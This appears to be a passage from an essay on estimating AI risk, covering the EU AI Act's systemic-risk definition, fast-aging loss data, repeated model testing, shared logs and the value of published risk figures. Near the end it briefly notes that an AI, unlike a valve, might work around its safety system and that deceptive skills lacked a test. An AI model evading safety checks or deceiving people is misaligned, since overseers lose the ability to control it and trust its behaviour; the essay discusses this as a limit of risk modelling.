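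Suppose 500 European banks use the same small, old model to screen payments, and a fault in it blocks payments for a day. A bank supervisor would call that systemic. It probably would not qualify as a systemic risk under the AI Act, because the risk doesn't come from advanced capabilities. But one person who uses a leading model to help build a weapon could create a systemic risk under the Act, even if no bank or AI system fails.

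Hacker and colleagues think the most convincing reading of the Act counts a risk as systemic if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in older ones. A model could then lose its systemic-risk status when a better one appears, even if it is as dangerous and widely used as before. They prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A threshold based on users comes closer to measuring accumulation than one based on computing power, but it doesn't show whether the users would fail together.

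### Data that banks and climate scientists lack

AI models change so quickly that a loss record soon goes out of date. The best-known models solved about 20% of Cybench's tasks in early 2025 and more than half by October. Losses from 2024 therefore reflect attackers with much weaker tools, and UBS's five-year window of market prices would be far too long here. Murray and colleagues' "state of the art" is now over a year old, and much stronger models have come out since, so their saturated case is probably more relevant today.

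AI developers have a kind of evidence that banks lack, because they can repeat a test. A developer can give a new model the same 100,000 requests as the old one and compare the answers, whereas a bank can apply 2007 prices to its present positions but can't find out how today's traders would have reacted. If 40 of the new model's answers contain a costly mistake, the 95% interval for its error rate is roughly 29 to 54 in 100,000. At $200 a mistake, a customer who sends a million similar requests a year should expect to lose about $80,000, and an insurer could use that figure to set a premium.

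Testing one copy of a model also provides information about every other copy, which is not true of people or houses. But this similarity also makes losses accumulate, because an input that causes one copy to make a mistake will usually do the same to the rest. Developers can't use the 40 mistakes to estimate how often a bad update will make every copy fail at once. They would need records of past updates, including faulty ones they caught before release.

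Logs can help reconstruct how an AI failure spread, in far more detail than the evidence left by a flood allows. But the developer, the company that adapted the model and the user may each hold a different part of the log, often under confidentiality agreements. Reed and colleagues add that some risks arise only when technologies from several suppliers interact, so no supplier's own tests would reveal them. Combining these records across companies would probably improve estimates of joint losses more than further tests of individual models.

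### Are the estimates worth making?

Murray and colleagues argue that AI companies can't justify their safeguards without estimating risk. Many companies promise to add protections once a model reaches some level of dangerous capability, but such a promise doesn't show how much the protections reduce the harm, or whether they are sufficient. Publishing numbers also lets experts see where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "high" may find that one expects ten times as many attackers as the other.

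The nuclear and aviation industries moved from describing risk to quantifying it for similar reasons. However, engineers can test a valve thousands of times, and a valve can't work around the safety system as an AI might. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. They had no suitable test for some important skills, such as deceiving people, so they had to assume that scores on hacking tasks give some indication of those skills.

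People can easily keep using a published figure after such warnings are forgotten. An AI loss estimate used in a regulation or a capital requirement could gain as much authority as a bank's own capital figures, with much less evidence to support it.

The model is more reliable for comparing safeguards than for estimating total losses. If a safeguard halves the chance that an attack succeeds, and attackers don't respond by trying more often, expected damage halves whether there are 50 groups of attackers or 500. So an error in the number of attackers doesn't affect the comparison. A developer can use the model to choose between two safeguards, and can check whether the choice changes across the experts' full range of answers. An insurer setting a premium needs the total, which depends heavily on the quantities that the nine experts disagreed about most.
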